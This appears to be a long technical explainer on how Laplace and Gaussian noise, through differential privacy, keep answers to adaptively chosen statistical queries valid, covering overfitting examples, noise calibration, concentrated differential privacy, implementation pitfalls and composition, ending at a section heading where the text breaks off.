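# How Laplace and Gaussian Noise Keep Answers Valid When a Dataset Is Queried Adaptively

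## Why answers mislead when questions depend on earlier answers

Adaptive data analysis means choosing questions about a dataset after seeing answers computed from it. Most real data work is adaptive. A researcher checks which variables are correlated with a disease, then fits a regression on those variables. An engineer scores a model on a test set, adjusts the model and scores it again. A second research group reads the first group's paper and tests a new hypothesis on the same public data. Classical confidence intervals and significance levels assume that analysts chose their questions before anyone looked at the data. When that assumption fails, an answer can describe the dataset exactly and still be badly wrong about the population the data came from.

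Since 2014, researchers have had a general remedy, which is to add a measured amount of random noise to each answer. The noise makes each answer slightly less exact, but it protects against false conclusions by limiting how much the answers can depend on any single data point.

### The setting

The population is an unknown probability distribution P over possible data points, and the sample S consists of n independent draws from it. A statistical query, also called a linear query, is a function q that assigns each possible data point a number between 0 and 1. The analyst wants q(P), the average of q over the population, but can compute only q(S), the average over the sample. If q is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, q(P) is the prevalence of diabetes in the population and q(S) is its prevalence in the sample. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork,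 Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which opened the subject, used statistical queries because they cover means, correlations and the error rates of classifiers, and because most standard analyses of independent data can be done with such queries alone.

The mechanism is an algorithm that holds the sample. The analyst sends it a query q₁, receives an answer a₁, uses that answer to choose q₂, and so on for k rounds. The full list (q₁, a₁), …, (q_k, a_k) is the transcript. The analyst may be careful, careless or malicious and may use any procedure to pick the next query, but sees the sample only through the mechanism's answers.

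*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) defines two kinds of accuracy. A mechanism has sample accuracy if, with a stated probability, every answer a_j lies within a stated distance of q_j(S). It has population accuracy if, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer lies within α of q_j(P). Both guarantees must hold for every analyst and every population. A mechanism that reports q_j(S) has perfect sample accuracy. Only population accuracy is useful to the analyst, but the mechanism cannot check it because it does not know P.

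### Questions fixed in advance

When the analyst writes down all k queries before anyone draws the sample, exact sample averages do very well. For one such query, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that q(S) misses q(P) by more than α at no more than 2·exp(−2α²n). The probability that at least one of k queries misses is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound, so it is at most 2k·exp(−2α²n). Setting this equal to β and solving for α gives

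α = √( ln(2k/β) / (2n) ).

The guaranteed error depends on the number of queries, k, only through its logarithm. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, it is 4.3 percentage points for a single query, 7.3 points for a thousand queries and 9.4 points for a million. The sample size needed to guarantee an error of α grows like log(k)/α². Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the log k term is the Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment in classical statistics for testing many hypotheses at once.

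Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed query q and a random sample S. It no longer applies if q depends on S, even if only through a few earlier answers.

### Reading off the sample with one query

The course notes *Overfitting with SQs* (Sorrell, 2026) give an extreme example with only two queries. They number the possible data points 1, 2, 3, … and make the first query q(x) = 2⁻ˣ. Multiplying the exact sample average by the sample size n gives the sum of 2⁻ˣ over the points in the sample, and the positions of the ones in that sum's binary digits identify the points. For a sample of points 2 and 5, the sum is 0.01001 in binary, with ones in the second and fifth places. This method needs a sample without duplicates, which is nearly certain when the population is spread over enough values. The analyst now knows the whole sample and asks a second query that equals 1 on the points in it and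 0 everywhere else. The second query's sample average is 1, although its population average is close to 0.

Nobody would seriously ask that first query, and rounding each answer to a few digits would defeat it, as Huang (2019) notes in *Interactive data analysis, and the dangers of adaptivity*. The next attack uses queries any data analyst might ask, and rounding does not help against it.

### A majority vote on coin flips

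Suppose each data point in a population has 1,000 features and a label, all independent fair coin flips. The features carry no information about the label, so any rule that uses them to predict it is right exactly half the time. The mechanism holds n = 1,000 such points and answers queries with exact sample averages.

The analyst first asks, for each of the k = 1,000 features, how often that feature equals the label. The population value is always 1/2. The sample value behaves like the proportion of heads in n = 1,000 fair coin flips, which has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or about 0.016, so the answers are numbers like 0.49 and 0.52. These answers are all accurate, because the analyst could have written the queries in advance and so the bound for fixed queries covers them.

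Next the analyst builds a classifier, first reversing every feature that agreed with the label less than half the time. The classifier takes a majority vote of all the resulting features and settles ties with a coin flip. In the last query, the analyst asks how often this classifier is right.

1. After the correction, every feature agrees with the label on at least half of the sample. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the average agreement is 1/2 + 0.8/(2√n), which is about 51.3%.
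2. Pick a point of the sample at random and score each feature's vote +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A vote averages 0.8/√n and has a standard deviation very close to 1. The total of k votes therefore has mean 0.8·k/√n and standard deviation about √k.
3. The majority is right when the total is positive. The total is roughly normal, so this happens with probability Φ(0.8·√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

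For k = n, the classifier's accuracy on the sample is Φ(0.8), or 79%, but it is right 50% of the time on fresh points from the population. All 1,001 of the mechanism's answers are exactly correct for the sample, yet the last one is off by 29 percentage points for the population. That is about four times the error the bound allows for the same number of queries fixed in advance.

The gap widens with the number of features. Every row of the table uses n = 1,000, and the middle column is the Hoeffding bound with β = 0.05.

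| Features k | Guaranteed error for k fixed queries | Expected overestimate from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 49 points |

When k is small relative to n, the overestimate is close to 0.32·√(k/n). Smith and Ullman (2025), in the lecture *Adaptive Data Analysis*, present a version in which the analyst weights each vote by how far the feature's score was from one half. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, they give an overestimate of about 0.10, which falls to about 0.06 when the mechanism adds suitably sized Gaussian noise to the scores. The noise has to be large enough to obscure whether each score is above or below one half. Sorrell observes that the attack still works if the noise is much smaller than 1/√n, the scale of the chance deviations that the attack exploits. Rounding the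 scores to two decimals fails for a similar reason, since the features whose scores become exactly 0.50 are those that would contribute least.

The analyst's procedure of selecting promising variables and then fitting a model on them is routine. Statisticians have known since the 1980s that it can produce convincing fits to pure noise, an effect called Freedman's paradox. Dwork and colleagues give a variant with normally distributed attributes, in which the analyst finds the sign of each of d sample means and combines the signs into one linear model. The model's expected score on the sample is √(2/π)·√(d/n), but its true score is zero.

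Counting the queries the analyst might have asked shows where the error comes from. The signs could have fallen in 2ᵏ ways, so there were 2ᵏ possible final classifiers, any of which could have become query 1,001. A union bound over all of them is valid because the whole list is fixed before the sample is drawn. It replaces k by 2ᵏ inside the logarithm, so the guaranteed error becomes roughly 0.59·√(k/n), which is 59 percentage points in the example and too large to be useful. The argument extends to any analyst if the mechanism rounds its answers. With r possible values per answer, there are at most rᵏ sequences of answers, which limits the number of queries that can arise and keeps the error within about √(k·log r/n). For rounded sample averages, the worst-case error therefore grows like √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(log k/n) for fixed queries.

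Ordinary analysts seem to reach this worst case rarely. Dwork and colleagues took Kaggle's data science competitions as clear evidence of the problem, since entrants submit model after model against one test set and see a score each time. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred of these competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) offers part of the explanation, which is that each score is less useful to an attacker when there are more possible labels. The paper's best attack on the ImageNet image benchmark, which has 50,000 test points and 1,000 labels, inflated the measured accuracy by only about 3% after 5,000 queries. Still, an analyst who sees a score of 79% needs a guarantee, because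 the number alone doesn't show whether this is one of the rare bad cases.

### Data splitting

The obvious way to guarantee valid answers is to use each data point for at most one query. Data splitting does this by dividing the sample at random into k blocks of n/k points and answering each query from an unused block. The analyst's choice of query depends only on other blocks, so it is independent of the block used to answer it, and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Dividing data into a training set and a holdout set is the case k = 2.

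The price is sample size. For error α on all k queries with probability 1 − β, each block needs ln(2k/β)/(2α²) points, and the whole sample needs k times that:

n = k · ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a thousand queries fixed in advance need about 530 points in total, while a thousand adaptive queries answered by data splitting need about 530 points each, or 530,000. Data splitting's requirement grows linearly in k, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Splitting the 1,000 points of the coin-flip example would leave less than one point per query.

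Smith (2017), in the survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, adds two practical difficulties. Someone has to know k in advance, and everyone who shares the data has to agree on the partition, which is hard when research groups may not know of each other.

Reusing the whole sample and reporting plain averages requires no fewer points than data splitting. The vote attack forces an error of order √(k/n), so guaranteeing an error of α still takes on the order of k/α² points. Bassily and colleagues proved that mechanisms with suitable noise need only about √k/α², up to logarithmic factors. Data splitting remains the benchmark, however. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proved bounds for noisy answers improve on it only when both the sample and the number of queries are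 large.

### Differential privacy

Noisy answers work because they satisfy differential privacy, a property computer scientists devised in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a statistical database. Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in at most one data point. The sensitivity of a query is the most its value can change between neighbouring datasets. A statistical query averages n numbers between 0 and 1, so its sensitivity is 1/n, because changing one point changes the average by at most 1/n.

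A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

When δ = 0, the property is called pure differential privacy. If ε = 0.1 as well, an outcome with a 20% chance on one dataset has at most a 22.1% chance on any neighbouring dataset. A positive δ allows for rare events in which the bound on the ratio fails, and it must be far smaller than 1/n. Dwork and colleagues note that values around 1/n would let a mechanism publish a few people's records in full. When an analyst interacts with the mechanism over k rounds, the output is the whole transcript, and the inequality must hold for every analyst.

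Exact averages fail this test. Replacing one data point may move a sample average from 0.513 to 0.512. The probability of the output 0.513 then drops from 1 to 0, which no reasonable ε and δ allow. A private mechanism must therefore be random enough to hide a shift of 1/n.

Differential privacy would be of little help in adaptive analysis if it were not closed under post-processing. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any function of its output, then running M and then applying f is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. To prove this, suppose first that f is deterministic, and let E be a set of final results. The final result lands in E exactly when the output of M lands in the set of outputs that f maps into E. The definition already covers that set, so the same inequality holds. If f makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices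 and therefore also on average.

In an adaptive analysis, f represents how the analyst chooses the next query from the answers so far. This function may be very complicated, involving a scientist's intuition, a computer program or a committee meeting. If the answers so far are differentially private and the analyst has no other access to the data, then the choice of the next query is also differentially private with respect to the sample, with the same ε and δ. A mechanism designer therefore doesn't need to model the analyst and can work only on the answers.

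Older notions of stability can fail when an analyst processes an answer further. Statisticians had long known that a learning procedure generalises well if its result changes little when one data point changes. A sample average is stable in this sense, since it moves by at most 1/n. But the average of the query 2⁻ˣ encodes the entire sample in its binary digits. Changing one point barely moves this average, yet it completely changes a later query chosen from those digits. Differential privacy limits how much the probabilities of the outputs can change, regardless of the distance between the outputs, so later processing cannot magnify a small difference between them.

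Differential privacy limits overfitting, which is easiest to see for a single query. Suppose a differentially private procedure uses the sample S to choose a query q. Replacing one sample point with a fresh draw from the population barely changes the probability of choosing any particular q, so on average q cannot fit the sample much better than it fits fresh points. Dwork and colleagues state that the expected values of q(S) and q(P) differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. For ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, that limit is 10.5 percentage points for any such procedure. The coin-flip classifier, built from exact answers, had a gap of 29 points.

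### Where the idea came from

Researchers knew this bound on averages by word of mouth before anyone built a theory on it. Bassily and colleagues credit the connection to Frank McSherry and date it to 2008 at the latest. Dwork and colleagues, in an October 2014 draft of their paper, thank McSherry and Kunal Talwar for conversations about it. McSherry (2014) published a version in February 2014, in the blog post *Differential Privacy for Measure Concentration*, which applied the idea to a clustering problem. The clustering method projected data points onto a subspace computed from those same points, so the standard probability bounds, which require the subspace to be independent of the points, did not apply. McSherry and Dimitris Achlioptas had earlier dealt with this by repeatedly splitting the data. In the post, McSherry instead computed the subspace with differential privacy, which makes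 a bad event for any one point at most e^ε times as likely as it would be under independence. McSherry concluded that a differentially private learning process does not overfit its data much.

A bound on the average error still allows a large error in an unlucky run, and with thousands of queries some runs will be unlucky. Later in 2014, Dwork and colleagues proved that the error is small with high probability over a long series of k adaptive queries. Their method needs a sample that grows like √k, while data splitting needs one that grows like k. The same year, Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved the first limits on how many adaptive queries a mechanism can answer.

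## How Laplace and Gaussian noise limit the effect of one data point

A mechanism that adds noise draws a random number from a fixed distribution centred on zero, adds it to the sample average q(S) and reports the sum. The reported answer has a probability density centred at q(S). On a neighbouring sample S′, the density has the same shape but is centred at q(S′), which for a statistical query is at most 1/n away. If this shift changes the density by only a small factor at every possible answer, no single answer reveals much about any one data point.

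### The Laplace mechanism

The Laplace distribution with scale b has density (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b). Its graph is a sharp peak at zero with an exponential decline on both sides, and its standard deviation is √2·b. When the mechanism adds this noise, the density of an answer y on S divided by its density on S′ is

exp( (|y − q(S′)| − |y − q(S)|) / b ).

The two distances in the exponent differ by at most |q(S) − q(S′)|, which is at most 1/n, so the ratio is at most exp(1/(nb)) for every y. Setting b = 1/(nε) makes this limit e^ε. Integrating the densities over any set E of answers preserves the inequality, so Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E]. This is pure ε-differential privacy, meaning δ = 0.

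For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the scale is b = 0.01. Suppose replacing one data point moves the sample average from 0.513 to 0.512. An answer of 0.520 has density 24.8 on the first sample and 22.5 on the second, a ratio of e^0.1, or about 1.105. Every answer above 0.513 has exactly this ratio, because a Laplace density falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from its centre. This is the largest ratio the guarantee allows, so a smaller b would break it.

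The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 0.014. The average of 1,000 yes-or-no data points varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of up to 0.016, so the noise adds an error of similar size. The noise matters much less on larger samples because, for fixed ε, it shrinks like 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n. With 100,000 data points, the noise for one query is less than a tenth of the sampling error.

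The scale b depends only on n and ε, so the mechanism can publish it. The random draws must stay secret, and each answer needs a new draw. If two answers used the same draw, the analyst could subtract one from the other to get the exact difference between the two sample averages.

### The privacy loss

Normal noise needs a finer tool than a bound on the ratio. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of the same density ratio. Write p_S and p_S′ for the densities of the answer on the two samples. If the mechanism runs on S and produces the answer Y, the privacy loss is

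Z = ln( p_S(Y) / p_S′(Y) ).

Z is random because Y is. Suppose an observer knows that the sample is either S or S′ and sees only the answer. A positive Z is evidence for S, the true sample, and a negative Z is evidence for S′. The size of Z measures the strength of that evidence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the observer's best test is to compare the log-ratio Z with a threshold, so the distribution of Z determines how well the two samples can be told apart.

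Pure ε-differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε for any pair of neighbouring samples. With Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 and two sample averages exactly 1/n apart, Z equals +0.1 half of the time, equals −0.1 about 45% of the time, and lies in between the remaining 5%. An answer nearly always gives the strongest evidence that ε permits about which sample produced it, but this evidence favours the wrong sample almost as often as the right one, so the average of Z is only 0.0048.

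### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise of standard deviation σ. The normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)), so the log-ratio at an answer y is

( (y − q(S′))² − (y − q(S))² ) / (2σ²).

Write d for q(S) − q(S′), and write the answer as y = q(S) + σG, where G is a standard normal variable. The numerator becomes (d + σG)² − (σG)², which equals d² + 2dσG. In the worst case d = 1/n. Let μ = 1/(nσ), the shift between the two curves measured in standard deviations of the noise. Then

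Z = μ²/2 + μG.

The privacy loss of the Gaussian mechanism is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², so μ alone determines the distribution.

Since G can take any value, Z has no upper limit. Shifting a normal density by 1/n changes its height by a larger factor further from the centre. With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the ratio of the two heights is about 1.11 for an answer one standard deviation above q(S) and about 1.66 for an answer five standard deviations above it. No finite ε bounds this ratio for every answer, so the Gaussian mechanism never satisfies pure differential privacy.

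But extreme answers are rare, and the δ in the definition allows for them. Suppose the loss Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Any set E of answers splits into those with a loss of at most ε and the rest. The first part has probability at most e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E], by the bound on the ratio, and the second has probability at most δ. Adding these gives Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ, as (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires.

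### How much normal noise a given ε and δ require

The classical rule for the Gaussian mechanism applies a standard estimate of normal tails to the condition just given. For a statistical query it sets

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε),

and it is valid when ε and δ both lie strictly between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 0.053.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that this rule adds more noise than necessary for small ε and cannot extend to large ε. As ε approaches 0, the formula's σ grows without bound, although σ = 1/(2nδ) is enough to achieve ε = 0. They also proved that for practical values of δ, σ must be at least 1/(n√(2ε)). The classical formula shrinks like 1/ε, so it falls below this minimum when ε is large enough, near ε = 56 for δ = 10⁻⁶. The excess noise at small ε matters more for adaptive data analysis,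 because the bound e^ε − 1 + δ on average overfitting exceeds 1, and so is vacuous, once ε passes 0.69.

The classical rule for Gaussian noise adds more noise than necessary for two reasons. First, it uses an estimate of the normal tail, which a computer could evaluate exactly. Second, it requires that the privacy loss Z exceed ε with probability at most δ, a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. This condition counts the full probability of every answer with a loss above ε toward δ, although the definition already allows part of that probability through the term e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E].

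To find the exact requirement, consider the set E for which Pr[M(S) ∈ E] − e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] is as large as possible. It consists of all answers whose log-ratio exceeds ε, because including any other answer would lower the difference or leave it unchanged. On S, the log-ratio is normal with mean μ²/2, so this set has probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. On S′ the log-ratio has mean −μ²/2 and the same variance, which gives Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ). The Gaussian mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private for all statistical queries if and only if

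Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ.

This condition has no closed-form solution for σ, but its left side increases with μ, so we can find the largest permissible μ by binary search and set σ = 1/(nμ).

In the running example, replacing the tail estimate with exact tail probabilities reduces σ from 0.053 to 0.048. Using the exact condition as well reduces σ to 0.036, which gives less than half the classical variance for the same ε and δ. In their own experiments, Balle and Wang found that the variance fell by at least a third.

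The analyst knows the noise distribution and can use it to improve a noisy answer by post-processing, which does not weaken privacy. An analyst whose prior belief about the exact value is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance w² should multiply the noisy answer by w²/(w² + σ²), which reduces the expected squared error to that fraction of its original value. This helps only if the prior belief is sound, so the worst-case guarantees for adaptive queries do not rely on it.

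### Concentrated differential privacy

A pair (ε, δ) describes the Gaussian mechanism awkwardly, since the same σ satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. Concentrated differential privacy replaces all of these pairs by one number. Cynthia Dwork and Guy Rothblum proposed the idea in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). The version now in common use comes from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, who called it zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for all neighbouring samples and every t ≥ 0, the privacy loss satisfies

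E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ).

The right-hand side is the value of E[exp(tZ)] when Z is normal with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The definition thus requires the upper tail of the privacy loss to be no heavier, in this exponential sense, than the tail of that normal variable. For the Gaussian mechanism the loss is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², so the inequality holds with equality for every t when

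ρ = μ²/2 = 1/(2n²σ²).

The earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum separately bounded the mean of the privacy loss and its spread around the mean. Bun and Steinke gave an example showing that this guarantee can fail to hold after post-processing, though they noted that it never weakens by more than a constant factor. Their own definition gives the same guarantee after any post-processing, including the analyst's choice of the next query.

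A value of ρ translates back into ε and δ through a standard tail argument. For any t > 0, the probability that Z exceeds ε is at most E[exp(t(Z − ε))], which the definition bounds by exp(t(t + 1)ρ − tε). The best choice, for ε above ρ, is t = (ε − ρ)/(2ρ), and it gives δ = exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Solving for ε shows that the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ > 0 with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

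This conversion is convenient but slightly loose. The exactly calibrated σ of 0.036 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.00038, for which the formula gives ε ≈ 0.145 at δ = 10⁻⁶, although the true value is 0.1. For the classical σ of 0.053, the formula gives almost exactly 0.1, so using it to choose σ adds about as much unnecessary noise as the classical rule.

If a mechanism's privacy loss Z always lies between −ε and ε, as it does under pure differential privacy, then ρ = ε²/2 suffices. The proof uses the fact that the average of e^(−Z) is exactly 1, since it is the integral of p_S′/p_S weighted by p_S, which is the integral of p_S′. Hoeffding's lemma, a general bound for variables confined to an interval, gives E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t·E[Z] + t²ε²/2). Setting t = −1 makes the left side 1, so E[Z] ≤ ε²/2. Substituting this bound into the lemma gives E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ε²/2) for every t ≥ 0, as the definition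 requires.

### Which noise is better

Laplace noise of scale b has ε = 1/(nb), so ρ is at most ε²/2 = 1/(2n²b²). This is the same expression as for Gaussian noise, with b in place of σ. When b = σ, the two mechanisms have the same bound on ρ, but the Laplace noise has variance 2b², twice the Gaussian variance σ². A sharper analysis could hardly change this comparison for small ε, because ρ can't be less than the average privacy loss, as letting t approach 0 in the definition shows. For ε = 0.1, the average privacy loss is 0.0048 and the bound ε²/2 is 0.0050.

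Laplace noise also has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Ted's post on differential privacy, *The magic of Gaussian noise*, compares a million draws from each distribution with equal standard deviations. About 849 of the Laplace draws land more than five standard deviations from zero, while the Gaussian draws probably all stay within that range.

Tails matter because sample accuracy covers all k answers at once, so the largest noise value decides. A single Laplace variable exceeds b·ln(1/β) in absolute value with probability β. By the union bound, as Rogers and colleagues state it, all k Laplace values lie within

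b · ln(k/β)

of zero with probability at least 1 − β. For Gaussian noise the corresponding limit is

σ · √(2 ln(2k/β)).

The analyst's strategy does not affect either bound because the mechanism draws its noise independently of the queries. The table gives the limits for b = σ = 0.01 and β = 0.05.

| Noise values k | Laplace limit | Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
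| 10,000 | 0.122 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.168 | 0.059 |

These figures are for a fixed amount of noise per answer. Keeping the total privacy loss of k answers fixed would require both noise scales to grow with k.

For a single query with a prescribed ε and a small δ, Laplace noise has a clearly smaller standard deviation than Gaussian noise, even though the evidence so far favors Gaussian noise. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of Laplace noise is 0.014. For Gaussian noise it is 0.036 with exact calibration and 0.053 with the classical rule, and the guarantee is weaker because it permits δ = 10⁻⁶. Ted reports a similar gap for a count of people, which has sensitivity 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviations are 1.4 for Laplace and 3.7 for Gaussian.

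The distribution of the privacy loss explains the difference. Laplace noise produces a loss of almost exactly +ε or −ε in nearly every run, and never more than ε. Gaussian noise produces a normally distributed loss, which has no upper limit. This loss stays below ε with very high probability only if its standard deviation μ is several times smaller than ε, which requires more noise. At the exactly calibrated σ, μ is about 0.028, while ε is 0.1. If σ were 0.01, equal to the Laplace scale, the loss would exceed 0.1 about 17% of the time. With that σ, the smallest valid δ at ε = 0.1 is 0.009, which is far too large for a sample of 1,000, and the smallest valid ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 0.40.

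The hard ceiling that Laplace noise puts on each loss matters much less when there are many queries. The losses add up, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and by the central limit theorem the total is close to normal with either kind of noise. The mean and variance of each loss then matter more than its maximum. Laplace noise with b = σ is no better than Gaussian noise on those two measures, and the noise itself has twice the variance.

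Ted illustrates the reversal with 50 counts from medical records, where one patient can affect every count. For a total of ε = 1, each count needs Laplace noise of scale 50 under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only about 26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For these values of ε and δ, Gaussian noise has the smaller standard deviation for 8 or more counts. Part of its advantage arises because Ted's comparison holds the Laplace mechanism to the stricter requirement of δ = 0.

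The reversal comes later when δ is smaller, because a smaller δ requires more Gaussian noise but leaves pure Laplace noise unchanged. In the single-query example, reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the classical σ from 0.053 to 0.075. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues argue in *Count on Your Elders* that Laplace noise may be preferable in many settings for this kind of reason, particularly when δ must be small. For long lists of answers, the theory favours Gaussian noise. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* proves that, as the number of values in the output grows, no other additive noise has a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy in the strong-privacy settings that people typically use. This result is relevant to an analyst who plans thousands of adaptive queries, but one who plans only a handful may do better with Laplace noise.

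### What breaks the guarantee

The proofs above assume that replacing one data point moves the sample average by at most 1/n and that the noise has exactly the stated distribution. Either assumption can fail in practice. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025), Near, Darais and Lefkovitz call such pitfalls privacy hazards.

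Unbounded queries violate the first assumption. Average income is not a statistical query, because one very large income can move the average by any amount, and no finite noise scale is large enough for every case. The usual remedy is to clip each value to a range fixed in advance. With incomes clipped to between 0 and 200,000 and n = 1,000, the sensitivity is 200, and Laplace noise for ε = 0.1 has scale 2,000. Clipping also shifts the average if many people earn more than the upper limit. An analyst who sets that limit from the largest income in the sample has used the data without noise. Some other methods give guarantees for unbounded queries without a fixed range.

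A wrong sensitivity is harder to notice. A query with values between −1 and 1, such as the product of two standardised yes-or-no variables, has sensitivity 2/n, so a mechanism that assumes 1/n adds half the noise it needs. The true ε is then twice the stated value for Laplace noise, and the true ρ is four times the stated value for Gaussian noise. The failure probability δ of Gaussian noise can grow far more. With the exactly calibrated σ of 0.036 and ε still at 0.1, δ rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.0008, which is almost 1/n.

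Averages within a subgroup cause the same problem because their denominator depends on the sample. If only ten people in the sample have diabetes, one person can change the proportion of smokers among them by about a tenth, even when n is 1,000. The analyst can avoid this by asking two statistical queries, one for the proportion of the sample who are smokers with diabetes and one for the proportion who have diabetes, and dividing the noisy answers. Division is post-processing, so the guarantee covers the ratio, but the ratio may be very inaccurate when the subgroup is small.

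The second assumption, about the noise, fails on ordinary computers. The proofs treat noise as a real number, but a computer stores it as a floating-point number with limited precision. The random number generator can produce only certain noise values, so after addition and rounding, the set of possible answers depends on the exact average. Some answers may be possible when the average is 0.513 but impossible when it is 0.512. Seeing such an answer rules out the sample with average 0.512, so the density ratio for that answer is effectively infinite.

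Ilya Mironov first exposed this flaw in the Laplace mechanism in 2012, according to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025). *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise. In its experiments, the attack succeeded against the Gaussian samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and the Go programming language, including samplers that open-source privacy libraries rely on.

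The standard fix is to draw noise from a discrete distribution, whose values form a regular grid. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) cites the 2020 US census as an application of discrete Laplace noise. Google's privacy libraries draw discrete noise and round answers to a fixed grid. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) lists drawbacks of that approach: programmers must choose the grid in advance, and the guarantee gains a small δ, which complicates calculations with pure or concentrated differential privacy. Discrete samplers can also leak information through their running time. *Are We There Yet?* found that this time correlates with the size of the noise the samplers produce, including for one from Google. An observer with a precise clock could use it to estimate the noise and subtract part of it.

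These attacks matter most when the analyst is malicious, because they rely on the last binary digits of an answer or on exact timings. A scientist who reads three decimal places and uses them to choose the next query is unlikely to exploit either by accident. The limited precision barely changes the probability of each rounded answer, so the ratios that the proof needs still hold almost exactly. An incorrect sensitivity is more dangerous for an honest analyst, because it weakens the guarantee for every answer at the precision people use.

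## How the privacy cost adds up over many queries

A single noisy answer reveals little about any one data point, but an adaptive analyst may ask thousands of queries about the same sample. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss across all the answers, and some give much tighter bounds than others. For example, suppose a mechanism answers k = 10,000 adaptive queries about n = 1,000,000 data points and adds noise of scale 0.0085 to each answer, where the scale is b for Laplace noise and σ for Gaussian noise. Each Laplace answer is ε-differentially private with ε = 1/(nb) = 1/8,500, or about 0.000118.

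### Conditioning on the transcript so far

Composition holds however the queries depend on earlier answers, because the proof can work through the transcript one round at a time.

Take two neighbouring samples S and S′ and any possible transcript. The probability density of the answers on S is a product with one factor per round:

p_S(a₁) · p_S(a₂ | a₁) · … · p_S(a_k | a₁, …, a_{k−1}).

Each factor is conditional on all earlier answers. Given those answers, the query q_j no longer depends on the sample, because the analyst sees the data only through the answers. If the analyst also makes random choices, these have the same probabilities on S and S′, so they cancel in the ratio of the two densities. Round j is then a single noisy answer to a fixed query, which the single-query analysis already covers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

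Z = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k,

where Z_j is the privacy loss of round j given the transcript so far. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, start their analysis of composition from this identity.

The losses need not be independent, because the analyst may use early answers to pick a later query that separates S from S′ as widely as possible. But no query can separate them by more than 1/n, and each round adds fresh noise, so the bound on Z_j holds for every possible history. This is enough for the composition theorems to apply.

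### Simple addition

If the privacy loss from each of k answers is at most ε, the total is at most kε. If the answers have different values of ε, those values add up, as do any values of δ. In the example, Laplace noise gives a total of 10,000/8,500, or about 1.18. This is too large to be useful here, because the bound on average overfitting is vacuous above 0.69.

Steinke shows that no total lower than kε is possible under pure differential privacy. Suppose every query has a sample average exactly 1/n higher on S than on S′. If all k noise values are positive, every round has a loss of exactly ε, and the total is kε. This happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 queries. Under pure differential privacy, the bound must cover this event however unlikely it is. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, the bound can exclude it.

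### The random walk and advanced composition

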